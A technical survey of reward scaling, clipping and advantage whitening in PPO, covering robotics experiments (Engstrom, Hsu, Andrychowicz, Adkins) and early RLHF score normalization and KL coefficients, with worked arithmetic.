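In 2018, a Baselines user asked why the code tracks a discounted sum of rewards instead of the rewards themselves. A maintainer replied, in a thread reproduced on Lightrun as *Gamma in VecNormalize for rms updates*, that the critic and the policy learn from returns, so the returns should have a convenient size. Rewards of 100, −101, 102 and −99 are large but nearly cancel, so the returns stay small. Rewards of 10 at every step are smaller, but with γ = 0.99 they add up to returns of about 1,000. The code uses the learner's own γ so that the sum has the same scale as the returns used to compute the advantages.

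The return at a given step depends on future rewards, which are not yet available. The code therefore keeps a discounted sum of past rewards and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum, which it uses in place of the return's. With a reward of 10 per step, episodes of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the sum climbs from 10 to about 1,000 in every episode. Its standard deviation is about 199, so each reward becomes about 0.05 and the discounted return at the start of an episode becomes about 5.

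The running standard deviation can fail as a stand-in for the size of the return because it measures how much the sum varies, not how large it is. If the same task never ended, the sum would climb to 1,000 once and stay there, so its variance over all past data would shrink towards zero. After a million steps, the divisor would be about 7 and still falling, and the scaled return would be about 142 and still rising. Resets at the end of each episode prevent this in most robotics tasks.

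Subtracting the mean would change the task, as adding a constant to every reward did for the robot in the building. In the maintainer's example, an agent that earns 1 at every step does best by staying alive, but it would gain nothing from staying alive if the mean were subtracted.

The clipping step has a weaker justification, and the maintainer called it "a bit of a hack". Clipping rarely changes the rewards in tasks where they are steady, because one reward is usually much smaller than the spread of returns. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), which closely reproduces the Baselines code, found no clear evidence that clipping after scaling helps learning.

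### A first reward after 10,000 zeros

Clipping matters much more when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent receives nothing for 10,000 steps and then a reward of 1. The code updates the variance before it divides, so the variance covers all 10,001 values and is about 0.0001. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.01, raises the reward to 100, and clipping reduces it to 10. If the code divided before updating, the quotient would be in the thousands, but clipping would still reduce it to 10.

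The size of the first reward makes no difference, because the reward itself sets the standard deviation by which the code divides it. A first reward of 0.5 or 1,000 would also become 100. In general, a first nonzero reward at step n becomes about √n, so any first reward after about 100 steps hits the limit of 10. Later rewards of different sizes can hit the limit too while the divisor is still small. For example, a reward of 5 soon after a first reward of 1 would also count as 10.

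Now let the agent go on earning a reward of 1 every 1,000 steps, without an episode ending and without any change in its behaviour. With γ = 0.99, the scaled reward falls as follows:

| Reward | Step | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10,001 | 100 | 10 |
| 2nd | 11,001 | 14.8 | 10 |
| 4th | 13,001 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 11th | 20,001 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 101st | 110,001 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
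| Long run | | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The critic's target in the state just before the reward therefore drops from 10 to 5, although neither the task nor the policy has changed. Suppose the critic has learned to predict 10 there, and the next scaled reward is 6.6. The one-step error δ is then about −3.4, so the action that earned the reward looks worse than expected even though it did as well as before. Pop-Art avoids this by correcting the critic's last layer whenever the normalization statistics change. The Baselines code rescales the rewards without that correction, so the critic's predictions adjust only through further training.

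Huang and Ontañón (2020) used the procedure, with clipping to ±10, on similar tasks in a small strategy game in *Action Guidance*. In the hardest task, the only true reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of a match. They did not compare runs with and without scaling, so the arithmetic shows how scaling changed the rewards but not whether it harmed learning.

### Small differences in the code

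Published versions differ in how they handle the rolling sum between episodes. Engstrom and colleagues' pseudocode never resets it. Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym library of environments, discards the old sum on the last step of an episode and then adds that step's reward, which carries over into the next episode.

This hardly matters if every step brings a similar reward. It matters a lot if the reward comes at the end. Take episodes of 20 steps with a single reward of 1 on the last step and γ = 0.99. After a long run, the three rules imply these values before any clipping:

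| Treatment of the rolling sum | Standard deviation of the sum | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after the last reward | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Never reset | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| Reset just before adding the last reward | 0.05 | 19 |

Two programs that both "scale rewards by the standard deviation of returns" can thus differ by a factor of five on the same task.

According to a comment in the Gymnasium code, using a discounted sum makes no sense and remains only for compatibility with older versions. The maintainer's example of constant rewards is a good reply, because their own standard deviation is zero and every scaled reward would hit the clipping limit.

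### Multiplying by a constant in DDPG

Before anyone separately tested dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested the simpler operation of multiplying all rewards by a constant, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). Several earlier papers had done this, often with a constant of 0.1, when training with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). DDPG trains a critic to estimate Q(s,a) and updates the policy to raise that estimate. Henderson and colleagues varied the constant and ran each setting with five random seeds.

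The reward multiplier often had a large effect, but the effect varied by environment, and no single value was best in all of them. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the agent failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. Adding layer normalization, which standardizes the activations inside a network, changed how the multiplier affected the results. Henderson and colleagues took this as a sign that the effect comes from training deep networks by gradient descent.

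They recommended a more principled method than hand-picked multipliers and cited Pop-Art as a first attempt. Their results do not apply directly to PPO, which usually standardizes its advantages before each policy update, so a change in reward scale affects the policy mostly through the critic.

### Sixteen combinations of four tricks

Engstrom and colleagues asked how much of PPO's success came from details in the Baselines code that the PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out. They found nine such details and tested four of them fully, since testing all nine would have cost too much computation:

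- reward scaling
- clipping of the critic's loss
- a special initialization of the network weights
- a learning rate that falls during training

"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested four tricks, each switched on or off, in all 16 combinations. It trained PPO with each combination on two walking tasks, Humanoid-v2 and Walker2d-v2, using a range of learning rates and five seeds. Keeping only the learning rate with the best average reward for each combination left 80 agents per task. For each trick, the paper shows two histograms of final rewards, one for the 40 agents trained with it and one for the 40 trained without it.

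The histograms with and without reward scaling differed clearly, and the best rewards in the search required scaling. The same was true of the initialization and the falling learning rate, but Engstrom and colleagues do not claim this for clipping the critic's loss. The separate search over learning rates makes the result more convincing because it rules out the simplest explanation, that unscaled rewards only needed a different learning rate. The number of agents also helps, because a comparison of five seeds against five would have been weak evidence. Henderson and colleagues had found a statistically significant difference between two groups of five runs that used the same algorithm and identical settings.

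The histograms do not show the average gain from reward scaling. They also pool all settings of the other three tricks, so they cannot show whether scaling helps only in certain combinations. "Necessary" applies only to the settings that the team searched.

A second experiment measured the tricks only as a bundle. Adding them all to PPO raised the average reward by 17 to 20 percent, from 2,735 to 3,292 on Walker2d, from 2,142 to 2,513 on Hopper and from 674 to 806 on Humanoid. Tomar and colleagues likewise credit most of PPO's good performance to such tricks, including reward normalization, though they consider generalized advantage estimation especially important. They added the other tricks together, so their results do not isolate the effect of reward scaling either.

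Engstrom and colleagues also tested PPO without its limit on probability ratios, and TRPO (trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor) with the tricks added. For both algorithms, they searched over the tricks as well as the learning rates. Their hyperparameter tables list the settings selected on three tasks for each algorithm, and all six included some form of reward scaling. Four divided by the spread of returns and two by the spread of rewards. Some scaling seems to have been useful, but the exact divisor may matter less than the maintainer's argument suggests.

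### A constant does as well

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared dividing rewards by a running standard deviation with dividing them by a fixed constant. The constant performed just as well on the MuJoCo tasks. Scaling itself more than doubled PPO's average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper.

Hsu and colleagues propose that scaling rewards by a constant helps by bringing them to the size of the critic's first value estimates. In the Baselines setup for MuJoCo, the policy and critic have separate networks, the entropy bonus is zero, and PPO standardizes its advantages, so the constant would cancel completely if the critic's predictions grew in proportion to the rewards. At the start of training they do not, because the initial critic outputs small numbers whatever the task.

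Suppose a robot earns 5 points per step and an untrained critic predicts values between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the advantage is about 5/(1 − 0.9405) = 84 for an action in the middle of a long episode and about 5 for the last action. The critic changes them by only a point or two, so the advantages mostly reflect how many steps were left, an effect that a good critic would have subtracted. If the code divides the rewards by 100, the same advantages are about 0.84 and 0.05, and the critic's predictions are large enough to affect them.

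To check their account, Hsu and colleagues plotted the standardized advantages from the first 100 steps of training. If it is right, the distributions should be bumpy without scaling, because the rewards dominate, and smoother with it. The shape changed most on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, the three tasks where scaling also helped most. This fits their account but does not establish it, since the tasks with the largest returns could show both effects for another reason. A direct test would leave the rewards unscaled and start the critic with larger outputs. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether better initialization could replace reward scaling.

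The critic's difficulty may also last far beyond the first steps. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found that the critics in such algorithms fail to fit the true value function even after learning. Hsu and colleagues list an untuned critic learning rate of 0.00002 for their MuJoCo runs. With a million steps of data, their other settings give about 156,000 critic updates. Because Adam's steps are bounded, no weight could move by much more than 3 during the run. If the critic had the same kind of hidden layer as in Baselines, with 64 outputs between −1 and 1, its predictions could hardly exceed 200, but a robot that earns 3 points per step has a discounted return of up to 300.

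That slow critic could help explain why scaling alone doubled the reward here, while the entire bundle of tricks added at most 20 percent in the PPO experiments of Engstrom and colleagues. They tuned the critic's learning rate, and their rates without the tricks were 10 to 20 times higher than the one Hsu and colleagues used. If so, reward scaling partly makes up for a critic that learns too slowly for the size of its targets, and its benefit depends on how carefully the baseline without scaling is tuned.

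### What the running version still does

If a well-chosen constant works equally well, the main benefit of the running standard deviation is that nobody has to search for one. Someone training on a new task may not know whether returns will be near 5 or near 5,000, and Henderson and colleagues mention that rewards in HumanoidStandup can reach the millions. Searching for a constant takes extra runs for every task, whereas the running standard deviation provides a usable scale in the first run.

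The running version could also adjust to returns that grow as the policy improves, but only slowly, because it weights all past data equally. After a million steps, a new batch of 2,048 steps adds only 0.2 percent to the data. If the spread of returns jumps from 1 to 10 halfway through a run, the scaled returns have a spread of 10 just after the jump and still about 1.4 at the end. Late in training the divisor is close to a constant, which may be why the two schemes performed alike on the MuJoCo tasks.

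The running statistics also need to be saved with the model, which Stable Baselines allows, because a critic that learned from scaled rewards will be wrong if training resumes with fresh statistics. Gymnasium's *stateful reward* documentation warns that the scaling is incorrect when the wrapper is newly created or the policy has recently changed. Dividing by a constant avoids both problems. A compromise would be to estimate the divisor during an initial period and then freeze it, which Stable Baselines supports with a switch that stops the updates, but neither Engstrom and colleagues nor Hsu and colleagues tested this.

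The evidence from these studies also comes from simulated robots that receive frequent rewards, where the running statistics settle quickly and clipping rarely matters. It does not show that dividing by a constant and dividing by a running standard deviation are interchangeable when rewards are rare. Later tests on language models, which usually receive one score per response, did not reproduce the benefit of scaling.

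## Whitening advantages in PPO for control, 2017 to 2024

Reward scaling changes what the critic has to learn. Most PPO code also rescales on the policy's side, by whitening the advantages before each policy update. For a set B of n sampled actions, it replaces each advantage by

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\hat A_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B + 10^{-8}}$$

where μ_B and σ_B are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in B. The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. OpenAI Baselines does this late in the procedure:

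1. Play a fixed number of steps and compute the advantages with generalized advantage estimation.
2. Add the critic's predictions to the advantages, which gives the critic's targets.
3. Shuffle the steps and split them into minibatches.
4. Whiten the advantages within one minibatch, compute the policy loss and update the network.

The critic's targets are fixed in step 2, so whitening affects only the policy term. The ICLR Blog Track post stresses that the statistics in step 4 come from the minibatch, not the whole batch.

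### Whole batch or minibatch

A common setup for simulated robots collects 2,048 steps and splits them into minibatches of 64. An action keeps the same whitened advantage through every pass over the data if whitening uses whole-batch statistics, but with minibatch statistics the value changes on each pass because shuffling groups the action with different steps. An advantage of 1 might become 2 in a minibatch where advantages vary little and 0.5 in one where they vary widely.

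Whitening with minibatch statistics also limits outliers. No whitened value in a set of n can exceed √(n−1), which is about 7.9 for 64 steps and 45 for 2,048. This limit can change which action the updates favour. Suppose the policy picks actions A and B equally often, and A always gives a reward of 0. B gives 10 once in 200 tries and −0.04 otherwise, so it is about 0.01 better on average. Each advantage estimate also has noise of about 0.1. Around 85 percent of 64-step minibatches contain no reward of 10, and in those B looks worse than A by 0.4 standard deviations. In the rest, a reward of 10 becomes a whitened advantage of at most 7.9, instead of the 100 it would be if the divisor had stayed at 0.1. Averaged over many minibatches, the whitened advantages favour A. With statistics over 2,048 steps they favour B, because nearly every batch contains several rewards of 10 and the divisor varies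 much less.

*SeeUPO* (2026) proves that normalizing advantages with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole batch does not change the best policy for an update. The proof treats the batch as fixed, so it does not cover distortions caused by the standard deviation varying from one sampled batch to another.

### Subtracting the mean

The batch mean works as a baseline, with one small flaw: it includes the advantage of the very action it is subtracted from. If the samples are independent, the other n−1 advantages contribute nothing to the expected gradient, for the same reason that any baseline doesn't. The action's own share, 1/n, cancels a little of the signal:

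$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat A_i-\mu_B)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\right]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

The expected gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by 1.6 percent for a minibatch of 64, or by 0.05 percent for a batch of 2,048. Because steps from one episode are not independent, the error is larger in practice, but it still shrinks as the batch covers more episodes.

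Whitening can change individual advantages much more. If three actions have advantages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the whitened values are −0.84, −0.56 and 1.40. The first two actions did better than expected, but their advantages are now negative, so the update makes them less likely.

Whether this does harm depends on where the 0.4 came from. If the critic underestimates every state by about 0.4, subtracting the mean corrects its error. Such underestimation is common early in training, when the critic's estimates still lag behind the rewards. If the critic is right about the first two states and badly wrong about the third, the subtraction penalizes two good actions for the error in the third state. Over many samples these penalties cancel, since every action in those states receives the same shift. But a single batch may contain only one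 or two actions from a state, and one of them may be a promising action that the policy rarely tries. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), which removes whitening from PPO for language models, argues that such sign changes hamper exploration.

PPO's limit on probability ratios depends on the advantage's sign, as Hsu and colleagues' gradient formula shows. The baseline argument therefore holds exactly only for the first update on each batch, when all ratios are 1 and the limit is inactive.

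With a good critic, subtracting the batch mean flips the sign of few advantages. Exact advantages average zero in every state, so the batch mean differs from zero only by chance. If the advantages are normally distributed, about 4 percent change sign in a minibatch of 64 and 0.7 percent in a batch of 2,048. These are the advantages closest to zero, which have little influence on the update.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

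Dividing by the standard deviation scales all the centred advantages in the set by the same factor. An action with three times the advantage of another still has three times its weight, but the policy term grows or shrinks relative to the other terms in the objective. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as an adaptive learning rate that bounds the variance of the gradient.

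The same paper found that the factor also biased the gradient estimates in the code for Q-Prop and IPG. These policy-gradient methods subtract an action-dependent baseline, then add a correction term to remove the resulting bias. Their code normalized the first term but not the correction, so the correction no longer removed all the bias. The mismatch also lowered variance, and this accidental tradeoff was crucial to Q-Prop's reported gains.

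In ordinary PPO, whitening the advantages rescales the policy term of the loss but not the entropy bonus or the critic's loss. With an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and advantages of about ±0.01, the policy term and the entropy bonus are of similar strength. Whitening makes the policy term about 100 times stronger. It also strengthens the policy term relative to the critic's loss, which matters if the policy and critic share a network. Because whitened advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, a gradient-norm limit of 0.5 or an entropy coefficient tuned on one task has a more similar effect on another.

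Whitening can cause problems near the optimum. Once a policy has almost stopped improving, no action is much better than another, and the advantages may be +0.01 and −0.01. Whitening turns them into +1 and −1, the same values it gives to advantages of +10 and −10. This speeds up the last stretch of learning if the differences are real, but if they are critic errors, the policy takes full-sized steps in random directions. Such random steps also occur early in training, when the agent has not yet found any reward and the advantages are only noise.

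In a predictable environment, a more accurate critic leaves smaller advantages, which whitening then magnifies more. A good critic therefore helps with the sign changes but not with this magnification.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* argues that without whitening, the updates would shrink automatically as the advantages shrink. This holds for plain gradient ascent, but Adam cancels much of the shrinkage unless the gradients are small compared with its constant ε. Baselines sets ε to 0.00001, a thousand times PyTorch's default, so very small gradients do lead to smaller steps there, but whitening keeps the gradients too large for that to happen.

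### Two tests from 2020

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, tested per-minibatch advantage whitening on five MuJoCo tasks. For each task they drew 2,000 random configurations, which turned whitening on or off and varied the learning rate, PPO's ratio limit, gradient clipping and the normalization of observations and value targets. They trained three agents per configuration, about 30,000 in all. They then compared the 95th percentile of scores with and without whitening, which is roughly the score someone would get by trying 20 configurations and keeping the best.

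Whitening seemed not to affect performance much, and it was off by default in the other experiments. The default settings had no entropy bonus and used Adam, so two of the main ways the divisor could matter were missing or weakened. Comparing only well-tuned configurations also hides any effect whitening has on how hard it is to tune them.

Whitening did worse in a visual task. Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020), in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*, trained simulated robots to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. They used building scans from two collections, Gibson and Matterport3D, and ran every setting five times for 75 million steps. The score, from 0 to 100, combines success with the directness of the route.

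Removing whitening raised the score of a small vision network, trained with the settings of an earlier study, by about 3 to 4 points on Gibson and by 0 to 8 on Matterport3D, depending on the sensors. With a higher ratio limit and fewer, larger minibatches, the small network using only a colour camera scored 11 points on Gibson and 0 on Matterport3D with whitening, and 63 and 38 without it.

The difference was small with a larger vision network. Under the second group of settings, whitened agents scored about 2 points higher on Matterport3D. But performance sometimes collapsed during training and then recovered. The scores do not reflect these collapses because they come from each run's best checkpoint. Wijmans and colleagues recommend leaving whitening out.

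They suspected beforehand that a trick that works for one environment with one goal might not work for many buildings and many goals. One possible reason is that a few unexpected successes could change the divisor considerably from one batch to the next, since a successful stop earned several points and an ordinary step earned at most about a quarter of a point. Each batch held 128 steps from each of six buildings. The experiments do not test this explanation.

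### Percentile scaling and its lower bound

Hafner and colleagues wanted DreamerV3 to use one entropy coefficient, 0.0003, for every task. Whitening did not suit them, because it gives the advantages the same weight against entropy whether or not any reward is within reach. When rewards are sparse, the magnified noise can outweigh the entropy term, and exploration stagnates. They divide by the range of the returns instead:

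$$\tilde A_t=\frac{R^\lambda_t-v(s_t)}{\max(1,S)},\qquad S=\mathrm{EMA}\left(\mathrm{Per}(R^\lambda,95)-\mathrm{Per}(R^\lambda,5),\ 0.99\right)$$

R^λ_t is the estimated return, v(s_t) is the critic's prediction, and Per(R^λ, 95) is the 95th percentile of the returns in the batch. EMA is a moving average that keeps 99 percent of its old value at each update. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the smallest and largest returns stops a few exceptional episodes from shrinking the values for all the others.

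The divisor measures how much returns vary, not how much advantages vary. As the policy approaches the optimum, its advantages shrink while the returns may stay just as spread out, so the updates fade:

| Advantages | Range of returns | After whitening | After percentile scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 50 | ±1 | ±0.1 |
| ±0.01 | 50 | ±1 | ±0.0002 |
| ±0.01 | 0.5 | ±1 | ±0.01 |

In the second row, the policy term falls to about the size of the entropy coefficient, so the entropy bonus has a meaningful effect again. In the third row, dividing by 0.5 would have doubled the advantages, but the formula sets a lower bound of 1 on the divisor, so it can shrink advantages but not enlarge them.

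The bound matters most when rewards are rare. If only one return in 100 differs from zero, both percentiles are zero and so is their difference. Without the bound, the code would divide by zero or by whatever small range the critic's errors produce. Dividing by 0.001 would magnify those errors a thousandfold.

The bound works poorly when returns are small, because it is in absolute units. If a task's returns never exceed 0.001, the advantages stay tiny and the entropy term dominates, even though multiplying the rewards by 10,000 would not change the task. Percentile scaling therefore adapts to large rewards, but someone still has to choose sensible units for small ones.

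Hafner and colleagues removed their techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that return normalization mattered more than any other except one part of the world model's loss. Sullivan and colleagues applied percentile scaling to PPO. They kept the rule against enlarging advantages and found that the method worked best when combined with ordinary whitening.

### Higher scores, harder tuning

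Whitening is supposed to make PPO easier to tune, because advantages of a standard size should suit the same learning rate and entropy coefficient everywhere. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this. They compared plain PPO with six variants, each adding one operation:

- whitening advantages per minibatch
- percentile scaling of advantages, without the lower bound
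- percentile scaling with the lower bound
- symlog on the critic's targets
- symlog on the observations
- standardizing the observations

They ran every variant on five simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d) without reward scaling or clipping. They tested 625 settings, combining five values each for the policy's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, the entropy coefficient and λ. They ran each setting 200 times for every variant and robot, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

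The score Γ of a setting in one environment is its average return during training, rescaled so that the 5th percentile of all results there is 0 and the 95th is 1. Sensitivity is the difference between tuning separately for each environment and using the best single setting for all:

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\max_{h}\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_{h}\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

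Here h is a setting and e is an environment in the set 𝓔. If one setting scores 1.0 and 0.2 in two environments, a second scores 0.3 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.8 and 0.7, tuning each environment separately gives an average of 0.95. The best single setting is the third, which averages 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.2.

All three ways of normalizing advantages raised both the separately tuned score and sensitivity. Whitening raised the score by more than it raised sensitivity, so the formula implies that its best single setting also scored higher than plain PPO's. Whitening therefore helped even without separate tuning. Both forms of percentile scaling raised sensitivity by more than the score, so their best single settings scored lower than plain PPO's.

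The gains were uneven. These are average returns during training for the settings that the paper lists, apparently the best for each environment:

| Environment | Plain PPO | Whitening | Percentile scaling | With lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 39.0 | 37.0 | 34.6 | 35.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,312 | 2,369 | 2,221 | 2,216 |
| Hopper | 1,003 | 1,006 | 1,005 | 1,004 |
| Swimmer | 33.4 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 41.2 |
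| Walker2d | 761 | 825 | 847 | 832 |

The average improvement from whitening comes mainly from Swimmer and Walker2d, and Ant did slightly worse with it. The average might differ on five other tasks, which is consistent with the small effect that Andrychowicz and colleagues found.

Adkins and colleagues also asked which hyperparameters were most worth tuning for each environment. For plain PPO, the best pair to tune was λ and the entropy coefficient. With any of the three advantage normalizations, it was λ and the critic's learning rate. Normalizing advantages therefore made the entropy coefficient less important to tune, as its supporters expect, but made the critic's learning rate more important. A plausible reason is that the critic still had to predict unscaled returns, which differed greatly between robots, and normalizing the advantages doesn't change those targets.

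## Score normalization and reward whitening in early RLHF, 2019 to 2024

In simulated robotics, the simulator fixes the units of the reward and the learner has to cope with them. In RLHF the reward comes from a neural network that has learned to predict people's choices, so its units are a by-product of training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, faced this problem at OpenAI when they used PPO to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Their code standardizes three different quantities:

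- the reward model's scores, each time the reward model is trained
- the per-token rewards, in every minibatch
- the advantages, in every minibatch

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) documents all three. The post describes a reimplementation of OpenAI's code that closely matches the original learning curves on the style tasks.

### Scores without fixed units

People saw four responses to the same prompt and picked the best one. The reward model learned to give their choice a high probability under this formula:

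$$P(\text{choose } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Adding 5 to all four scores does not change the probabilities, so training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. But the gaps between scores do matter, and a gap of 1 between two responses corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring one. The spread of the scores depends on how consistently people choose and how well the model has learned to predict their choices. Noisier choices lead to smaller gaps, even if the quality of the responses is the same. The choices here were noisy. On the sentiment task, the researchers agreed with the hired labelers on 38 percent of the four-way comparisons, where random guessing would give 25 percent.

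Ziegler and colleagues therefore normalized the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference model. The code does this with a gain g and a bias b:

$$r(x,y) = g\,r_{\text{raw}}(x,y) + b, \qquad g = \frac{\sigma_{\text{target}}}{\sigma}, \qquad b = \mu_{\text{target}} - g\mu$$

1. Set g to 1 and b to 0.
2. Draw prompts from the task's dataset, let the reference model respond, and score the responses.
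3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores.
4. Set g and b with the formulas above, using a target mean of 0 and a target standard deviation of 1.

If the raw scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 4, then g is 0.25 and b is −0.75, so a raw score of 7 becomes 0.25 × 7 − 0.75 = 1.

The code runs this procedure before and after training the reward model. Before training, the scores come from a final layer with random weights, so their spread depends on the random initialization. Training changes the spread, so the code has to measure it again. In the summarization experiments, the team also retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random final layer. Without normalization, the scale of the policy's reward could have jumped at every retraining.

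The gain and bias stay constant between retrainings, so the mean of 0 applies to the reference model's responses, not the policy's. If the policy's responses come to average 2, their mean reward model score is two standard deviations above the reference model's, and the learner receives the full increase. Later experiments tested running score statistics, which instead change with the policy's scores.

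### The spread of scores and the KL coefficient

The spread matters because the score competes with the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that strikes the best balance between them:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The score enters only through the ratio r/β. Take a raw score with mean μ and standard deviation 4, trained with β = 0.2. In terms of the normalized score r, the raw score is 4r + μ, so

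$$\exp\!\left(\frac{4r+\mu}{0.2}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{0.05}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu}{0.2}\right)$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. The raw score with β = 0.2 therefore gives the same best policy as the normalized score with β = 0.05.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability, and their scores differ by one standard deviation. With normalized scores and β = 0.2, the best policy produces the higher-scoring response about 150 times as often as the other. With the raw scores and the same β, it does so about 485 million times as often. A coefficient copied from one project to another may therefore impose a very different penalty if the spread of the scores differs.

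The two summarization tasks used fixed KL coefficients (β), 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If the scores for each prompt were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the best policy would raise the average score by 1/β, at a KL divergence of 1/(2β²). For β = 0.1, that is 10 standard deviations and 50 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Real scores do not have an unbounded upper tail, and PPO does not necessarily reach the optimum. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between PPO and the optimum after two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments.

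On the style tasks they instead adjusted β to reach a chosen KL divergence, 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. After each batch, the code compares the measured divergence with the target:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

This rule makes the scale of the scores matter much less. If the scores were four times larger, β would rise by a factor of four and training would settle on the same policy. The change would take at least 70 of a run's about 1,950 batches, because β can grow by only 2 percent per batch. Score normalization matters more when β is fixed.

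Even with a fixed β, normalization does not make two reward models fully comparable. The standard deviation σ combines differences between responses to the same prompt with differences between prompts, but only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the best policy. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 3. Then σ is √10, about 3.2, and the normalized spread within a prompt is 0.32. If another reward model gives every prompt the same average, its normalized spread within a prompt is 1. With the same β, the penalty is about three times stronger relative to the first model's scores than to the second's.

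### Where the zero goes

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries of Reddit posts averaged 0. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT (2022), a model trained to follow general instructions, so that demonstrations written by its labelers averaged 0. Such a shift sets the zero point of the scores but doesn't change their spread.

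Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarization work with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They also set only the zero point, and used β = 0.05 at every size. On their validation data, which contain summaries from many different models, the scores had different spreads. Dividing β by the standard deviation gives a rough equivalent for normalized scores:

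| Reward model | Standard deviation of scores | Equivalent β for normalized scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.66 | 0.030 |
| 2.8B | 1.36 | 0.037 |
| 6.9B | 1.91 | 0.026 |

By this estimate, the penalty was about 40 percent stronger for the 2.8B model than for the 6.9B model at the same setting. This difference is modest compared with the factor of four in the example above, but it is confounded with the effect of model size.

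The zero point does not affect the best policy, but it matters when the code compares a score with a fixed number. Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to any story continuation that had no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. With normalized scores, this is one standard deviation below the reference model's average. If unnormalized scores had averaged −5, a score of −1 would have rewarded the model for breaking the rule.

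A similar problem could arise in the summarization replication, where Huang and colleagues gave a score of −1 to summaries that did not finish with an end-of-text token. They suspect that the original code did too. In two examples they print, summaries from the 1B reference model scored −3.4 and −4.0, so leaving out the end-of-text token would have raised both scores to −1. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely available implementation based on the replication, recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score instead of replacing it. Subtraction always lowers an unfinished response's score, regardless of where the reward model's zero point lies.

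Normalizing scores to average 0 for the reference model also makes the critic's first predictions right on average. In the 2019 code, the critic's output layer starts with all its weights at zero, so its first predictions are all 0. This matches the average normalized score of the initial policy, which is the same model as the reference.

### Whitening the per-token rewards

The 2019 code changes the scale again during PPO. Once it has combined the score and the KL deductions into per-token rewards, it passes all the rewards in a minibatch through a function called whiten:

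$$\mathrm{whiten}(r_t) = \frac{r_t-m}{s}\;(+\,m), \qquad s = \sqrt{v+10^{-8}}$$

Here m and v are the mean and variance of all the values in the minibatch. An option decides whether to add the mean back, and its name is easy to misread, because setting shift_mean to False is what adds it back. The steps are as follows:

1. Whiten the rewards and add the mean back.
2. Compute advantages and returns from the whitened rewards.
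3. Whiten the advantages without adding the mean back.

In an example from Hugging Face's post, nine rewards run from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Whitening widens the range to 0.05 to 3.15 and leaves the mean at 1.6.

In language-model RLHF, most tokens receive only a small KL penalty, and one token per response also receives the score. If the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the KL terms are negligible, the per-token reward variance is about 1/T for responses of T tokens. Whitening then multiplies each score by about √T (4.9 for 24 tokens, 16 for 256), and the critic has to predict these larger returns.

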